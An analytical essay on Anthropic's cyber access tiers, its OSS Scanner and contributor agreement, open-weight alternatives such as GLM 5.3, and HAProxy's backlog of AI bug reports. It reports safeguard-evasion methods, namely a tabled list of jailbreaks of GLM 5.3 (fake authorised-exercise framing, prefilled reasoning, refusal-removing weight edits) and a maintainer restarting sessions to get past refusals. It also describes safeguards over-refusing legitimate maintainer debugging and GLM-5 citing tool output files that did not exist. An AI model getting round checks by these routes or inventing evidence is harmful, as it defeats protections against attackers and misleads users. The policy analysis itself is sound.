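Anthropic's cyber safeguards block some honest users' work. Through its Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which it rebuilt on 6 October 2026, Anthropic checks who these users are and then relaxes the safeguards for them. Two days later it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that runs its strongest models on open-source projects and sends the results to the maintainers. Tarreau is unhappy with both. He thinks the CVP gives the most to people who pester maintainers, and he believes Anthropic asks for the rights to his code in the OSS Scanner agreement.

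### The Cyber Verification Program before and after 6 October

In July the programme had a single level of access. It was free and covered only Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet models, so nobody could get Mythos through it. Approval lifted the blocks on dual-use work. Anthropic's examples of such work were exploiting vulnerabilities and developing offensive tools.

The new version has three tiers, each of which includes a Mythos model. The table combines Anthropic's current rules with Claude Opus 5.5's test scores on 50 simulated attacks, which come from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

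| Level | Who may apply | What Anthropic unblocks | Result on 50 attack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | – | Nothing beyond everyday secure coding | All 50 blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability triage and validation | 46 blocked |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also authorised penetration testing and exploit development | None blocked, 34 completed |
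| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Also high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | No score reported |

Opus 5.5 also completed 34 tasks with no safeguards at all, so on this test Red Team Access costs the user nothing.

Individual maintainers can get only Defense Access. They need a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for penetration-testing firms and in-house teams that mainly attack systems to test them. It covers up to 75 people, and review takes two weeks or more. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access jointly with the US government. HAProxy Technologies could apply as an organisation, but Defense Access would best fit a team that mostly writes and repairs a load balancer.

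Tarreau writes on HAProxy's blog that the Defense tier "performs extremely poorly at discovering bugs", based on a graph from Anthropic that doesn't measure bug discovery. The graph shows results from Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which requires a model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. Defense Access is supposed to block such attacks. It would be failing if it blocked 46 of 50 attempts to find a bug in the user's own source code, but the graph doesn't show whether it does. A score for finding and reproducing bugs under Defense Access would have been far more useful to maintainers.

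### Which version Tarreau describes

Tarreau says he completed Anthropic's verification hoping to get Mythos, but it "still grants no access" to the model. Anthropic says every tier includes Mythos. Each statement is consistent with a different version of the programme.

The Linux Foundation gave Tarreau a six-month subscription to Claude Max, a plan with a large usage allowance. It was due to expire in December, so it probably began around June. He also had a verified account through the foundation. Under the rules in force that summer, verification could not have given him access to Mythos, so his complaint was accurate at the time.

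The new programme was six weeks old when the essay appeared on 19 November. Anthropic had told existing members that it would move them to the appropriate new tier, including Mythos 5.1, without their having to reapply. Members on a Max plan could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models. Under these terms, Tarreau should have had Mythos, but he writes that every change to the process means starting over.

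Anthropic may have failed to move his account, or he may have been using a different one, since approval for one account does not carry over to another. He may also have written the sentence before October and left it in. He had already finished a draft when he heard about OSS Scanner, which opened on 8 October. But he wrote or revised at least one part of the essay in November, because there he dates the new programme to "last month". His account does not show which explanation is right.

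He also noticed no meaningful difference in blocking between his verified account and a work account without any security access. He does not say which model he used. The old programme covered Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.7 and Sonnet 5, but Opus 5.5 was added only on 6 October. If he compared the accounts on Opus 5.5 before that date, his verification did not apply to it, which may explain why he saw no difference. If he used Opus 5, verification should have reduced the blocking, and Anthropic's scheme was not working for him.

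Tarreau's criticism of Defense Access clearly concerns the new version. He found it identical to the access he already had on his personal account. But if Anthropic had already moved that account to Defense Access, he was comparing the tier with itself.

Tarreau suspects that the October change made things worse for open-source developers, and he is partly right. The old programme's single level could unblock exploit work, but the new one reserves exploit development for Red Team Access, which individuals cannot get. Existing members keep their old terms on the older models, so the change mainly hurts newcomers. Few maintainers want to build exploits, but many want reproducers, which should count as the "vulnerability validation" that Defense Access allows. However, Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks in every tier, and an input that crashes HAProxy closely resembles one. Anthropic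 also warns that its safeguards may block permitted work in all three tiers.

When a model refuses, Tarreau usually ends the session and starts again. This can take three or four attempts, and sometimes he gives up and accepts the weaker Opus 4.8. If restarting works for him, it may also work for an attacker, unless Anthropic notices the pattern and closes the account. Exempting verified maintainers from these refusals would therefore save them a lot of time and might reduce protection only slightly.

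For a maintainer, access to Opus 5.5 without safeguards would also matter more than access to Mythos 5.1, the version Anthropic offered in October. In the benchmark table of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scores 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. It also leads by 81.3% to 78.3% on CVE Rediscovery, which, judging by its name, tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities again. The later Mythos 5.2 scores higher than either model on both benchmarks, with 76.3% and 89.6%.

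### Does access favour the people who do the least work?

Tarreau mainly accuses Anthropic of giving more access "to those causing harm" and no better access to the people who reproduce, fix and backport bugs. He is referring to security professionals who send maintainers reports of unexploitable bugs and then demand CVEs to look more relevant than their competitors.

The admission rules partly support Tarreau. A security firm can be considered for Red Team Access if it has one item from a short list, which includes a recent CVE credit. An in-house team has to supply several things, including proof of the company's security programme, confirmation that somebody authorises each test in advance, and evidence of the team's skill. HAProxy's disputed severity scores showed how little a CVE number can mean. Anthropic accepts a CVE credit as a credential, which gives security firms another reason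 to demand CVEs.

Approved members may also look for bugs in other people's software and report them, if they work independently and not for a client. A security firm with Red Team Access can therefore run Mythos on HAProxy with fewer blocks than HAProxy's lead developer can.

But the individuals who send Tarreau reports get no more access than he does, because Anthropic also limits bug bounty hunters and independent researchers to Defense Access. Firms in the higher tier, Red Team Access, must also use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks, and one CVE credit does not guarantee approval. Most of what Red Team Access adds, such as breaking into running systems, is on Tarreau's own list of things developers don't need. Maintainers would lose little by being confined to Defense Access if it reliably let them find, reproduce and fix bugs, but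 Tarreau's real complaint is that, in his experience, it doesn't.

He also has no evidence that people with privileged access send most of the bad reports. The two unusable Mythos batches did come from somebody with access, but HAProxy's team had worked hard to get them. The hundreds of other reports could have come from almost any model, and people without verified accounts can also forward findings they don't understand.

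#### Why Anthropic vets organisations

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users talk to the model directly, because they can try to steer it towards an attack. Anthropic therefore wants to know a good deal about anyone who gets direct access with the safeguards lowered.

An organisation is easier to check and control than an individual. It has a registration number and perhaps an accreditation that Anthropic can look up, and an administrator who can remove an employee's access. It can issue managed devices, which make a stolen password less useful. If a maintainer's personal account had exploit development unblocked, anyone who hijacked it would get a tool that builds working attacks, and no employer's security team would be watching.

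Approving one company can also lead to many discoveries, since a company with paid security staff can plainly do more with a model than one volunteer can. Anthropic says participants in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code found 5,500 between April and October. The comparison is rough, because the first figure comes from a survey of some participants and Anthropic does not say how many of those vulnerabilities were in open-source code.

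These are good reasons to be strict about exploit development, but much weaker reasons to interrupt a known maintainer who is debugging his own program. Tarreau has led HAProxy publicly since 2000, and Anthropic could confirm his role in a few minutes. In June, Anthropic had promised to prioritize maintainers of critical open-source software, among others, as it expanded Glasswing.

Anthropic was not entirely free to choose who could use Mythos 5. After the June export controls, it restored access for some US organisations with the US government's approval, and in August it was still working with the government to widen access. That may be why nothing came of Tarreau's request, even though his contacts apparently considered it legitimate.

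#### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI also has schemes for vetted security work. In an example from OpenAI, the standard GPT-5.5 declines to write an exploit for a known flaw in React, a toolkit for building web pages, and offers a version scanner instead. With Trusted Access for Cyber, the model builds a vulnerable test server and writes exploits for it.

Tarreau compares Anthropic's programme with another OpenAI programme, Daybreak. He was told that Daybreak had rejected HAProxy Technologies' security team twice in recent months without explanation. He adds that this was before "their CVP updates", but doesn't make clear whose updates he means or whether the team has reapplied since.

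The rejections suggest that companies can have trouble getting access too, since a company's security team was applying on behalf of widely used software. But the story is second-hand, and without knowing what the team asked for or what evidence it sent, nobody can say whether OpenAI misjudged the application. The story does suggest that changing vendors would not have solved Tarreau's problem at the time.

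#### Credits and subscriptions

In August Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits for open-source security. The credits are for patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways that other projects can copy, and more ambitious work against whole classes of attack. Funding patches is close to what Tarreau wants. But the credits go to organisations that help maintainers, beginning with a few large pilot grants, so a maintainer benefits only if one of those organisations picks their project.

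At face value, $35 million would buy about 146,000 developers a $20 monthly subscription for a year. Anthropic's obstacle to offering maintainers a cheap plan is therefore probably deciding whom to trust with one, rather than paying for it.

Nor is it quite true that maintainers got nothing, since Tarreau had his Max subscription, though it was temporary and didn't include Mythos.

Tarreau's employer, HAProxy Technologies, had another way to get findings from a Mythos model. Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a paid product that scans a company's code and returns findings with suggested fixes. Users don't interact with Mythos directly. Tarreau doesn't say whether HAProxy Technologies considered this option, and it wouldn't help a volunteer project without a company behind it.

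### A $20 plan for public projects

Tarreau would rather have AI companies check the code than the person. By his figures, GitHub hosts 225 million developers and 800 million projects. He proposes that an AI company sell these developers a cheap subscription that lifts the current restrictions for work on public projects. The model would work on a copy on the developer's machine as long as it did not differ too much from an authorised public version. He suggests that Microsoft, which owns GitHub and already sells an AI coding assistant, might want to offer this.

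The code check is easy to build. Git, the system that GitHub and most open-source projects use to record changes, identifies every version by a hash computed from its contents. A program can use these hashes to quickly find the published version a local copy started from, then measure what has changed since.

But an attacker can download HAProxy too, so this check has the same weakness as Tarreau's proposal to lift the safeguards whenever the user provides the source code. Requiring a GitHub account would not stop the attacker, because anyone can open one. The plan as Tarreau states it therefore provides no way to distinguish a maintainer from an impostor.

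A stricter version could require the user to have permission to merge changes into the project's official repository, which GitHub already records. The AI company would have to specify which repository is official, because anybody who copies HAProxy into his own account gets full control of the copy. It would also need another method for the Linux kernel, because most kernel developers send their changes by email and have no special rights over the copy on GitHub. The company could check the kernel's list of maintainers and send a confirmation to the address given there.

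A patient impostor might still gain access. A contributor to xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, spent more than two years earning trust, became a maintainer and then hid a backdoor that was discovered in 2024. But a malicious maintainer can already add flaws to the software that everyone installs, so helping him find existing crashes in it adds much less danger than helping a stranger would. This is a good argument for relaxing the safeguards for maintainers, provided they use the model only on their own project.

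That limit also addresses much of the worry about stolen accounts. A thief could use the unblocked model on only one program, and would still have to find a bug in that program before the maintainer noticed. Exploit development could stay blocked, since Tarreau doesn't ask for developers to be allowed to do it.

He thinks the plan would be cheap to run because a security review spends most of its time building and running test programs, which uses few tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. He has used 10% or more of his weekly allowance only once, after searching HAProxy for bugs for two full days. But his own subscription nominally allows twenty times the usage of Anthropic's basic paid plan. If the weekly limits scale the same way, 10% of his allowance is twice the basic plan's whole allowance. A $20 plan might cover his ordinary weeks but not a serious search, and a Mythos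 model would cost more. At Anthropic's list price for Mythos 5.2, $20 buys half a million tokens of output, or two and a half million of input.

Defense Access already offers part of this in principle, because an individual with a basic plan can apply for it. But Anthropic asks these applicants for an ID and a description of their work, which identifies them but doesn't prove which project they maintain. If Anthropic also verified that, it could reasonably let a maintainer do more on their own code than it lets a bug hunter do.

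### OSS Scanner

According to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. That backlog already gave Anthropic a good reason to send maintainers findings faster. OSS Scanner does this by skipping the review for projects that agree to check the findings themselves.

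A core maintainer enrolls a project by sending a pull request (a proposed change) that adds it to a list in Anthropic's GitHub repository. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains that the service borrows its criteria from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software. It accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure and to users' security, especially those that many people use or that handle data from strangers. Brand-new projects usually don't qualify, but HAProxy very probably would.

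According to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the project gets an initial scan and a bundle of reports by email. Each report explains a suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, with a proposed fix if there is one. Later scans look for new vulnerabilities and old ones the scanner missed. How often they run depends partly on demand and on how widely people use the project.

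Unchecked findings have no 90-day publication deadline, but one may start if Anthropic later validates a finding and tells the maintainers. Projects can pause the reports or leave.

These reports contain much of what the Mythos batches lacked. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Anthropic that its reports, including the raw ones, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them at once.

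Penetration testers checked 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version of the scanner. They came from 48 projects.

| Testers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure | 85 | 88% |
| Real, but a duplicate | 11 | 11% |
| Invalid | 1 | 1% |

curl's maintainers were much harder to satisfy, accepting only 11% of their November findings as vulnerabilities and treating most of the rest as ordinary bugs. The two results are compatible. The testers saw only findings of high or critical severity, while curl received the whole range. People had also been running AI scanners on curl for more than a year, so few serious bugs were left to find. And curl's maintainers judged the findings against their own threat model, which outsiders often misunderstand. Anthropic itself admits that the reports can exaggerate severity or get a project's security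 assumptions wrong. A project that joins should therefore expect mostly real bugs, but not 88% vulnerabilities.

The service helped curl but also created work, because the maintainers often had to write the fixes themselves. Anthropic says the service is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities. HAProxy fixes such vulnerabilities within days, but its maintainers have a backlog of AI-generated reports and might not welcome another bundle.

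Tarreau objects to the scanner itself, saying developers cannot control the model, make it examine a particular area closely or have it try different approaches to one bug. He is partly wrong, because maintainers can say in advance what to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what kinds of patches would help. HAProxy's maintainers, for example, could tell it to concentrate on the HTTP/3 code and ignore anything that requires access to the configuration file.

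Maintainers cannot converse with the model. If a report leaves out a step, or the proposed fix would break a legitimate use, they cannot ask the model to try again while it still has the whole search in its context. Anthropic chose this design, in line with its August argument that receiving a finished patch is safer than steering the model. A maintainer with a reproducer can continue with Opus 5.5, if it cooperates, but the lost context matters for deep bugs, as it did with the Mythos batches.

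Anthropic (2026) announced the scanner as part of a wider "Cyber Mission" and conceded that Glasswing's participants had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced the risk enough. Reporting vulnerabilities faster will help only if maintainers have time to deal with them.

### The contributor agreement

Tarreau first welcomed OSS Scanner as progress. Then he read the contributor licence agreement that Anthropic requires developers to sign before they join. Under such an agreement, a contributor gives a project's owner permission to use their work.

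The three clauses he objects to closely resemble clauses in the individual agreement of the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. The copyright sentence he quotes is the same as Apache's except that it names "the Company" instead of "the Foundation".

| Clause | Anthropic's, as Tarreau presents it | Apache's individual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | A permanent, irrevocable licence to copy, change, sublicense and distribute "Your Contributions" | The same |
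| Patents | "The same about patents" | Covers only patents that the contribution infringes, alone or combined with the project that receives it |
| Entitlement | The signer is legally entitled to grant the licence | The same, and if an employer has rights in the work, the signer must have its permission or a waiver |

Tarreau takes the copyright clause to mean that Anthropic can do whatever it likes with "the software submitted to the scanner". If he has read it correctly, he is right to be alarmed. HAProxy's main licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code on the same terms. But a company with the right to sublicense HAProxy could sell a closed version. He suspects that Anthropic wants the rights in order to train its models.

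The scope of Anthropic's agreement depends on what "Your Contributions" means, and Tarreau does not quote a definition. Apache's agreement defines a contribution as original work intentionally submitted to the foundation for inclusion in its products or their documentation. If Anthropic kept that definition along with the rest of Apache's wording, its agreement would cover what a maintainer sends to Anthropic's repository, which is the pull request with the project's details and any later changes he proposes there. It would not cover HAProxy's own code, because the scanner reads a copy that is already public and nobody is submitting HAProxy for inclusion in an Anthropic product.

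This reading is very probably right. Companies commonly ask for such an agreement from anyone who proposes a change to one of their public repositories, and OSS Scanner takes applications in the form of proposed changes. The clause also grants rights to people who receive "software distributed by the Company", which makes much more sense for additions to Anthropic's repository than for a program that Anthropic only scans.

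Tarreau's point about entitlement also weakens his reading. Many people own parts of HAProxy's code, and he is right that one maintainer cannot sign away the others' rights. If an agreement tried to take those rights, the signer's assurance that he could grant them would be false, and Anthropic could not rely on the licence. A company that wanted the rights to HAProxy would need every owner's consent. The narrower reading avoids this problem, because a maintainer can easily license a few lines that he wrote himself.

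The patent clause also looks harmless if it has Apache's limits. It would cover patents that the submitted project details infringe, and a short project description is unlikely to infringe any. Without those limits, the clause could be much broader, and a company's lawyers would be right to want the full text before letting an employee sign.

Even on the narrow reading, a maintainer who adds build scripts or copies part of his program into a pull request may be licensing that material, so he should send only what he has the right to give. Someone employed to work on the project may need his employer's permission. If Anthropic's definition does include the code of the projects it scans, Tarreau is right, and the developers who signed have a serious problem. He says several hundred seem to have done so.

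Anthropic does not appear to have answered him publicly by early December. It could settle the matter by adding one sentence to the sign-up page saying that joining the scanner gives Anthropic no new rights to the project's code.

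## Autumn 2026: open-weight models as a substitute

Tarreau had alternatives to Claude. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own machines. No company can suspend such a copy the way Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, or add a stricter classifier to it. By November he was trying several models from other companies, one of them because Anthropic had published a warning about it.

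### A model on Tarreau's own machine

*Find bugs in YOUR code using OpenCode, Llama.cpp and Qwen3.6* (Tarreau, 17 May 2026) describes a set-up for people who want to search their own programs for bugs. Qwen3.6 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and llama.cpp is a free program that runs such models. OpenCode is a coding agent. It carries out the model's requests to open files, search for functions or run commands, and returns each result to the model until the model produces an answer. Without an agent, the user would have to paste in the code, and the model could not follow a function call into another file.

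Tarreau had long used llama.cpp for simpler jobs, such as classifying patches for backporting. On an ordinary processor, its command-line version starts quickly and can resume from a point where the model has already processed its instructions. With his AMD MI50 graphics cards, the command-line version took about six seconds to start each time, which adds up to 100 minutes for a thousand patches. The server version avoids this delay by keeping the model loaded between requests, which also suits an agent that sends one request after another.

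A local model is useful for bugs that are still secret, because the code and the report never leave the machine. However, a model small enough to run on one machine needs more guidance. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl ran a Qwen3.6 model on a Mac laptop with 32 GB of memory, and it reviewed each of two web applications in under 90 minutes. But it needed the job divided into six small tasks, with exact file paths and search commands. Gemma4, a similarly small model, lost track of its instructions when given the whole job in one prompt.

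At work, Tarreau has since used a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a local graphics card. He reports "very satisfying results and acceptable speeds", but does not say how many bugs it found.

### Anthropic's warning about GLM 5.3

Anthropic's warning was about GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said when it announced the model on 14 August that it had kept the base model of GLM 5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this training included practice at finding vulnerabilities.

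As a precaution, Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* rightly calls these guardrails temporary. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already noted in its assessment of GLM 5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

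Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, set out Anthropic's concern on 29 September that anyone could now download a model with the kind of exploit-building ability that had led the company to restrict Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) summarises the measurements in *GLM-5.3*. On known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, GLM 5.3 built a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. In another trial, with less than an hour of supervision from a human expert over a day, GLM 5.3 found several unknown vulnerabilities in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

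Anthropic also tried three ways around the model's safeguards:

| Method | How often it worked |
|---|---|
| Telling the model that it is taking part in an authorised attack exercise | 64% |
| Writing the beginning of the model's private reasoning for it | 92% |
| Editing the weights to remove its tendency to refuse | 100% |

The third method cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing on its first attempt. Most attackers would not have to pay that, because several developers published edited copies within days of the release. None of the methods worked on Claude models with safeguards. The comparison is partly unequal because outsiders cannot edit Claude's weights, but that difference is also what worries Anthropic. The test ran no code, so it shows how readily the model helped, not whether the attacks would have succeeded.

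Anthropic sells a competing product and so has an interest in this conclusion, but its evidence is specific. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM 5.3, calling it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

In his essay on HAProxy Technologies' blog, Tarreau calls the publication "what amounted to an advertisement" for Anthropic's strongest competitor. He concedes that Anthropic did not mean it that way, but sees it as part of a "long war on open weights". He sensibly concluded that a model that will help with exploits after a little persuasion probably won't refuse, as Opus often did, to look for the cause of a crash. He tried GLM 5.3 and says he is grateful for the hint.

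### Half as many candidates

On a first pass, GLM 5.3 found roughly half as many bug candidates as Opus 5.5. It was faster and cheaper, and it found at least one real bug that Opus missed. Tarreau also ran a first test of Large 4, a new model from the French company Mistral, which had emphasised its usefulness for security. He thought it was at least as good as GLM and, subjectively, somewhere between GLM and Opus 5.5.

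Tarreau's tests were informal, and he has not published the prompts, the number of runs or the lists of findings. The number of candidates each model listed also doesn't show how many real bugs it found. For example, if Opus lists 100 candidates and GLM lists 50, but each list contains 20 real bugs, GLM is better for a maintainer who has to check them all, whereas Opus is much better if most of its extra 50 are real. Tarreau still wanted to use Opus to check sensitive changes until his subscription ran out in December, and he was exploring whether he could help GLM find more complex bugs. This suggests that he considered Opus better at finding those.

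GLM does better on CyberGym, a public benchmark, where Axios reports that it scored 84.5%, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model taking the benchmark gets a description of a known vulnerability and has to produce an input that triggers it. That is closer to writing a reproducer than to searching a program for unknown bugs, so GLM could score well and still find fewer candidates in HAProxy. A model that is good at writing reproducers would still be valuable to Tarreau.

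Z.ai ran these tests inside Claude Code at the highest reasoning effort, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a second article with that title. A maintainer who runs GLM with simpler tools or less effort may get worse results.

### Running the cheaper model twice

Tarreau suggests that one would "probably just need to run it twice". He had argued in the spring that an attacker could do the same with a small model. If each run independently has a 50% chance of finding a particular bug, both runs would miss it 25% of the time, so two runs would find 75% of such bugs.

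This is the best case for two runs that each find half the bugs in a program, because it assumes that every bug is equally hard to find. The table compares it with two other invented cases. In each, the program has 100 bugs and one run finds 50 of them on average.

| How hard the bugs are for the model | Found by one run | By two runs | By four runs | Share of the second run's findings that repeat the first |
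|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a 50% chance with every bug | 50 | 75 | 94 | 50% |
| It has a 90% chance with half of them and 10% with the rest | 50 | 59 | 67 | 82% |
| It always finds half of them and never the rest | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

More runs won't reveal a bug that the model cannot recognise. Tarreau can use the last column to decide whether to keep running GLM. More runs are worthwhile if its second list is mostly new and the new entries are real bugs. If the second list nearly repeats the first, he should change the instructions or the model.

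More runs also produce more false positives. A second run costs little in computing, but it doesn't save HAProxy's developers any time if it adds another hundred weak candidates to the backlog of reports they already have from Opus and GLM.

### Four models on the same code

The real bug that only GLM caught does not prove that the two models consistently miss different bugs, because a second run of Opus might have caught it too. Nohl's comparison is more systematic. Four models reviewed a financial application of about 150 files, and three of them also reviewed a voting application of about 85. All worked from the same 600-line description of how to do a security review. The table gives raw findings, including false ones.

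| Model | Financial app, one prompt | Financial app, several smaller prompts | Voting app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 43 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | 28 | 54 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 (small, local) | – | 49 | 34 |
| Gemma4 (small, local) | 12 | 17 | – |

Each model also found genuine problems in the financial application that the others missed. GLM-5 found seven, Gemma4 found three, and Claude and Qwen found two each. Gemma4, which found the fewest problems in total, noticed that permission checks had been commented out in five places, which Claude had missed. Only two of the 53 vulnerability categories across both programs appeared in all four models' findings. That overstates the disagreement, since Gemma4 never saw the voting application, but the unique findings support using a second model.

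The gain from smaller prompts is more relevant to Tarreau's test. Claude and GLM-5 each reported nearly twice as many findings when Nohl split the work into steps. That increase is about as large as the difference Tarreau saw between Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3, so better instructions might have closed much of the gap, though they might equally have helped Opus. The models' ranking also changed between the two programs, which is a good reason not to generalise from a first pass over HAProxy.

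Nohl's experiment has its own weaknesses. The small models got more detailed instructions than Claude, so it did not compare the models alone. GLM-5 cited output files from security tools that did not exist, a milder version of the forged debugger session that curl received in 2025. Missing permission checks in a web application are also very different from a rare sequence of packets that crashes a load balancer written in C.

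Nohl also had Claude Fable 5 plan the reviews and combine the results. To keep clients' code private, Nohl showed it file names and other outlines but no source code, and it never refused. HAProxy's code is public, but Tarreau could divide the work the same way to avoid refusals, with Claude planning the search and GLM reading the code.

### How far behind open models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM 5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In other tests it was closer to Opus 4.5 from November 2025, so it was four to seven months behind overall. For GLM 5.3, Blanco reports a CAISI estimate of about four months behind the best US models. Anthropic's exploit tests are consistent with that estimate, since GLM 5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, which was announced between four and five months before GLM 5.3's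 weights came out.

GLM 5.3 does less well on long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was behind those of the leading closed models. All these estimates mainly concern attacks, and nobody seems to have measured the gap between open and closed models in finding and fixing bugs in programs like HAProxy.

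AISI sees the delay as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic makes the same argument for Project Glasswing, whose participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Four months is enough time to fix many bugs if maintainers get usable reports.

Once an open model is nearly as capable as Claude, attackers use it instead. The opposing argument is that the checks on Claude then mostly hinder people who follow the rules, but those people can switch to the open model too, as Tarreau is doing. As the gap narrows, restrictions protect less and hinder defenders less. They matter most while the gap is wide, which is also when maintainers most need access. HAProxy benefited from the head start mainly because a colleague of Tarreau's had access to Mythos.

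Anthropic already treats bugs as lower-risk when other widely available models can find them, and a strong open-weight model like GLM 5.3 increases the number of such bugs. By Anthropic's own reasoning, its checks should therefore become more lenient about searching source code and studying crashes. The case for restricting exploit development with the newest Mythos models is stronger, because they remain ahead of any model an attacker can download.

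Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that even Mythos Preview needed such caution. On 6 October, as Blanco reports, he wrote that GLM 5.3 had been downloadable for more than a month with little public evidence that anything had changed. He thinks the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open model. But by October people had already had several months to fix bugs with Mythos's help, which they would not have had if it had been accidentally released in April. A month is also a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Lambert himself expects the real answer to take years.

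## November and December 2026: from found bugs to fixed bugs

Somebody had to check the findings of every model Tarreau used. When he published his essay on 19 November, HAProxy's developers still had 300 to 400 reports from Opus and GLM to review.

### HAProxy's backlog

Two or three of the reports, between 0.5% and 1%, looked serious at first glance. On HAProxy Technologies' blog, Tarreau says this ratio "is not unusual" and that the total effort of dealing with those few is what matters.

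He doesn't say how long a report takes. If it takes two hours on average, the backlog amounts to 600 to 800 hours, or 15 to 20 weeks of full-time work for one developer. That is 200 to 400 hours for each report that looked serious. Two hours may be too low, because Stenberg estimated hours to days for curl. At a full working day per report, the backlog would keep one person busy for more than a year.

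Tarreau reviews every report, not just the two or three that look serious, because he wants to fix any bug that could affect HAProxy's stability in the long run. A project that cared only about vulnerabilities could delete the rest. Another good reason to review them all, which he doesn't mention, is that a first glance shows only how a model describes a bug. Models often misjudge severity, so a bug may be more or less serious than its report suggests.

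The team can, however, take the serious reports first and handle the less urgent ones in public, as ordinary bugs, over several releases.

### The three flaws disclosed on the same day

The vulnerabilities that HAProxy Technologies disclosed on 19 November included a small mistake in a safety check that could stop the whole program. HTTP/2 sends messages in pieces called frames, and a request whose headers don't fit into one frame continues in CONTINUATION frames. A crafted series of these made HAProxy move the data in its buffer by a valid amount, but the check treated that amount as impossible and stopped the process.

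The second flaw involved trailers, which are extra header fields a client sends after the body of a request. If the trailers filled the buffer, HAProxy could not pass them on, because it keeps part of the buffer in reserve. The request then waited for space that would never become free, until another check detected this and stopped the process. The third flaw was the same problem in HTTP/3, which administrators have to enable.

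An attacker needed only one connection and no password, and could repeat the attack after every restart. The two HTTP/2 flaws affected every branch from 2.6 onward. Yet a report that read "this check rejects a valid value" would probably not look serious at first.

Nobody has said publicly whether AI helped to find these flaws. The bulletin credits Yuqi Qiu and Xiang Li of Nankai University with the first and Adam Crawford with the second. It credits no one with the third and does not explain how any of them were found. HAProxy's developers may have found the third while looking for flaws similar to the second, but that is a guess. The three flaws are therefore not evidence for or against AI's ability to find bugs.

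### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has the same problem on a much larger scale. The table shows Anthropic's dashboard figures for 2 November 2026. At the end of the month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave the same totals for reported and patched bugs.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
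| The firms judged valid | 6,009 |
| Maintainers had received after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers had received directly from Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Maintainers had received in total | 5,087 |
| Maintainers had acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers had patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Most of the 37,966 candidates are therefore not known to be bugs. The 3,225 direct reports skipped the outside review, so the stages are not a single pipeline, and those reports may contain false positives.

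The first delay is in reporting bugs to maintainers. The firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but maintainers had received only 1,862 of the reviewed findings. Some of the remaining 4,147 are duplicates or bugs that maintainers would probably decline to fix, because Anthropic counts both as valid. But Anthropic also says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

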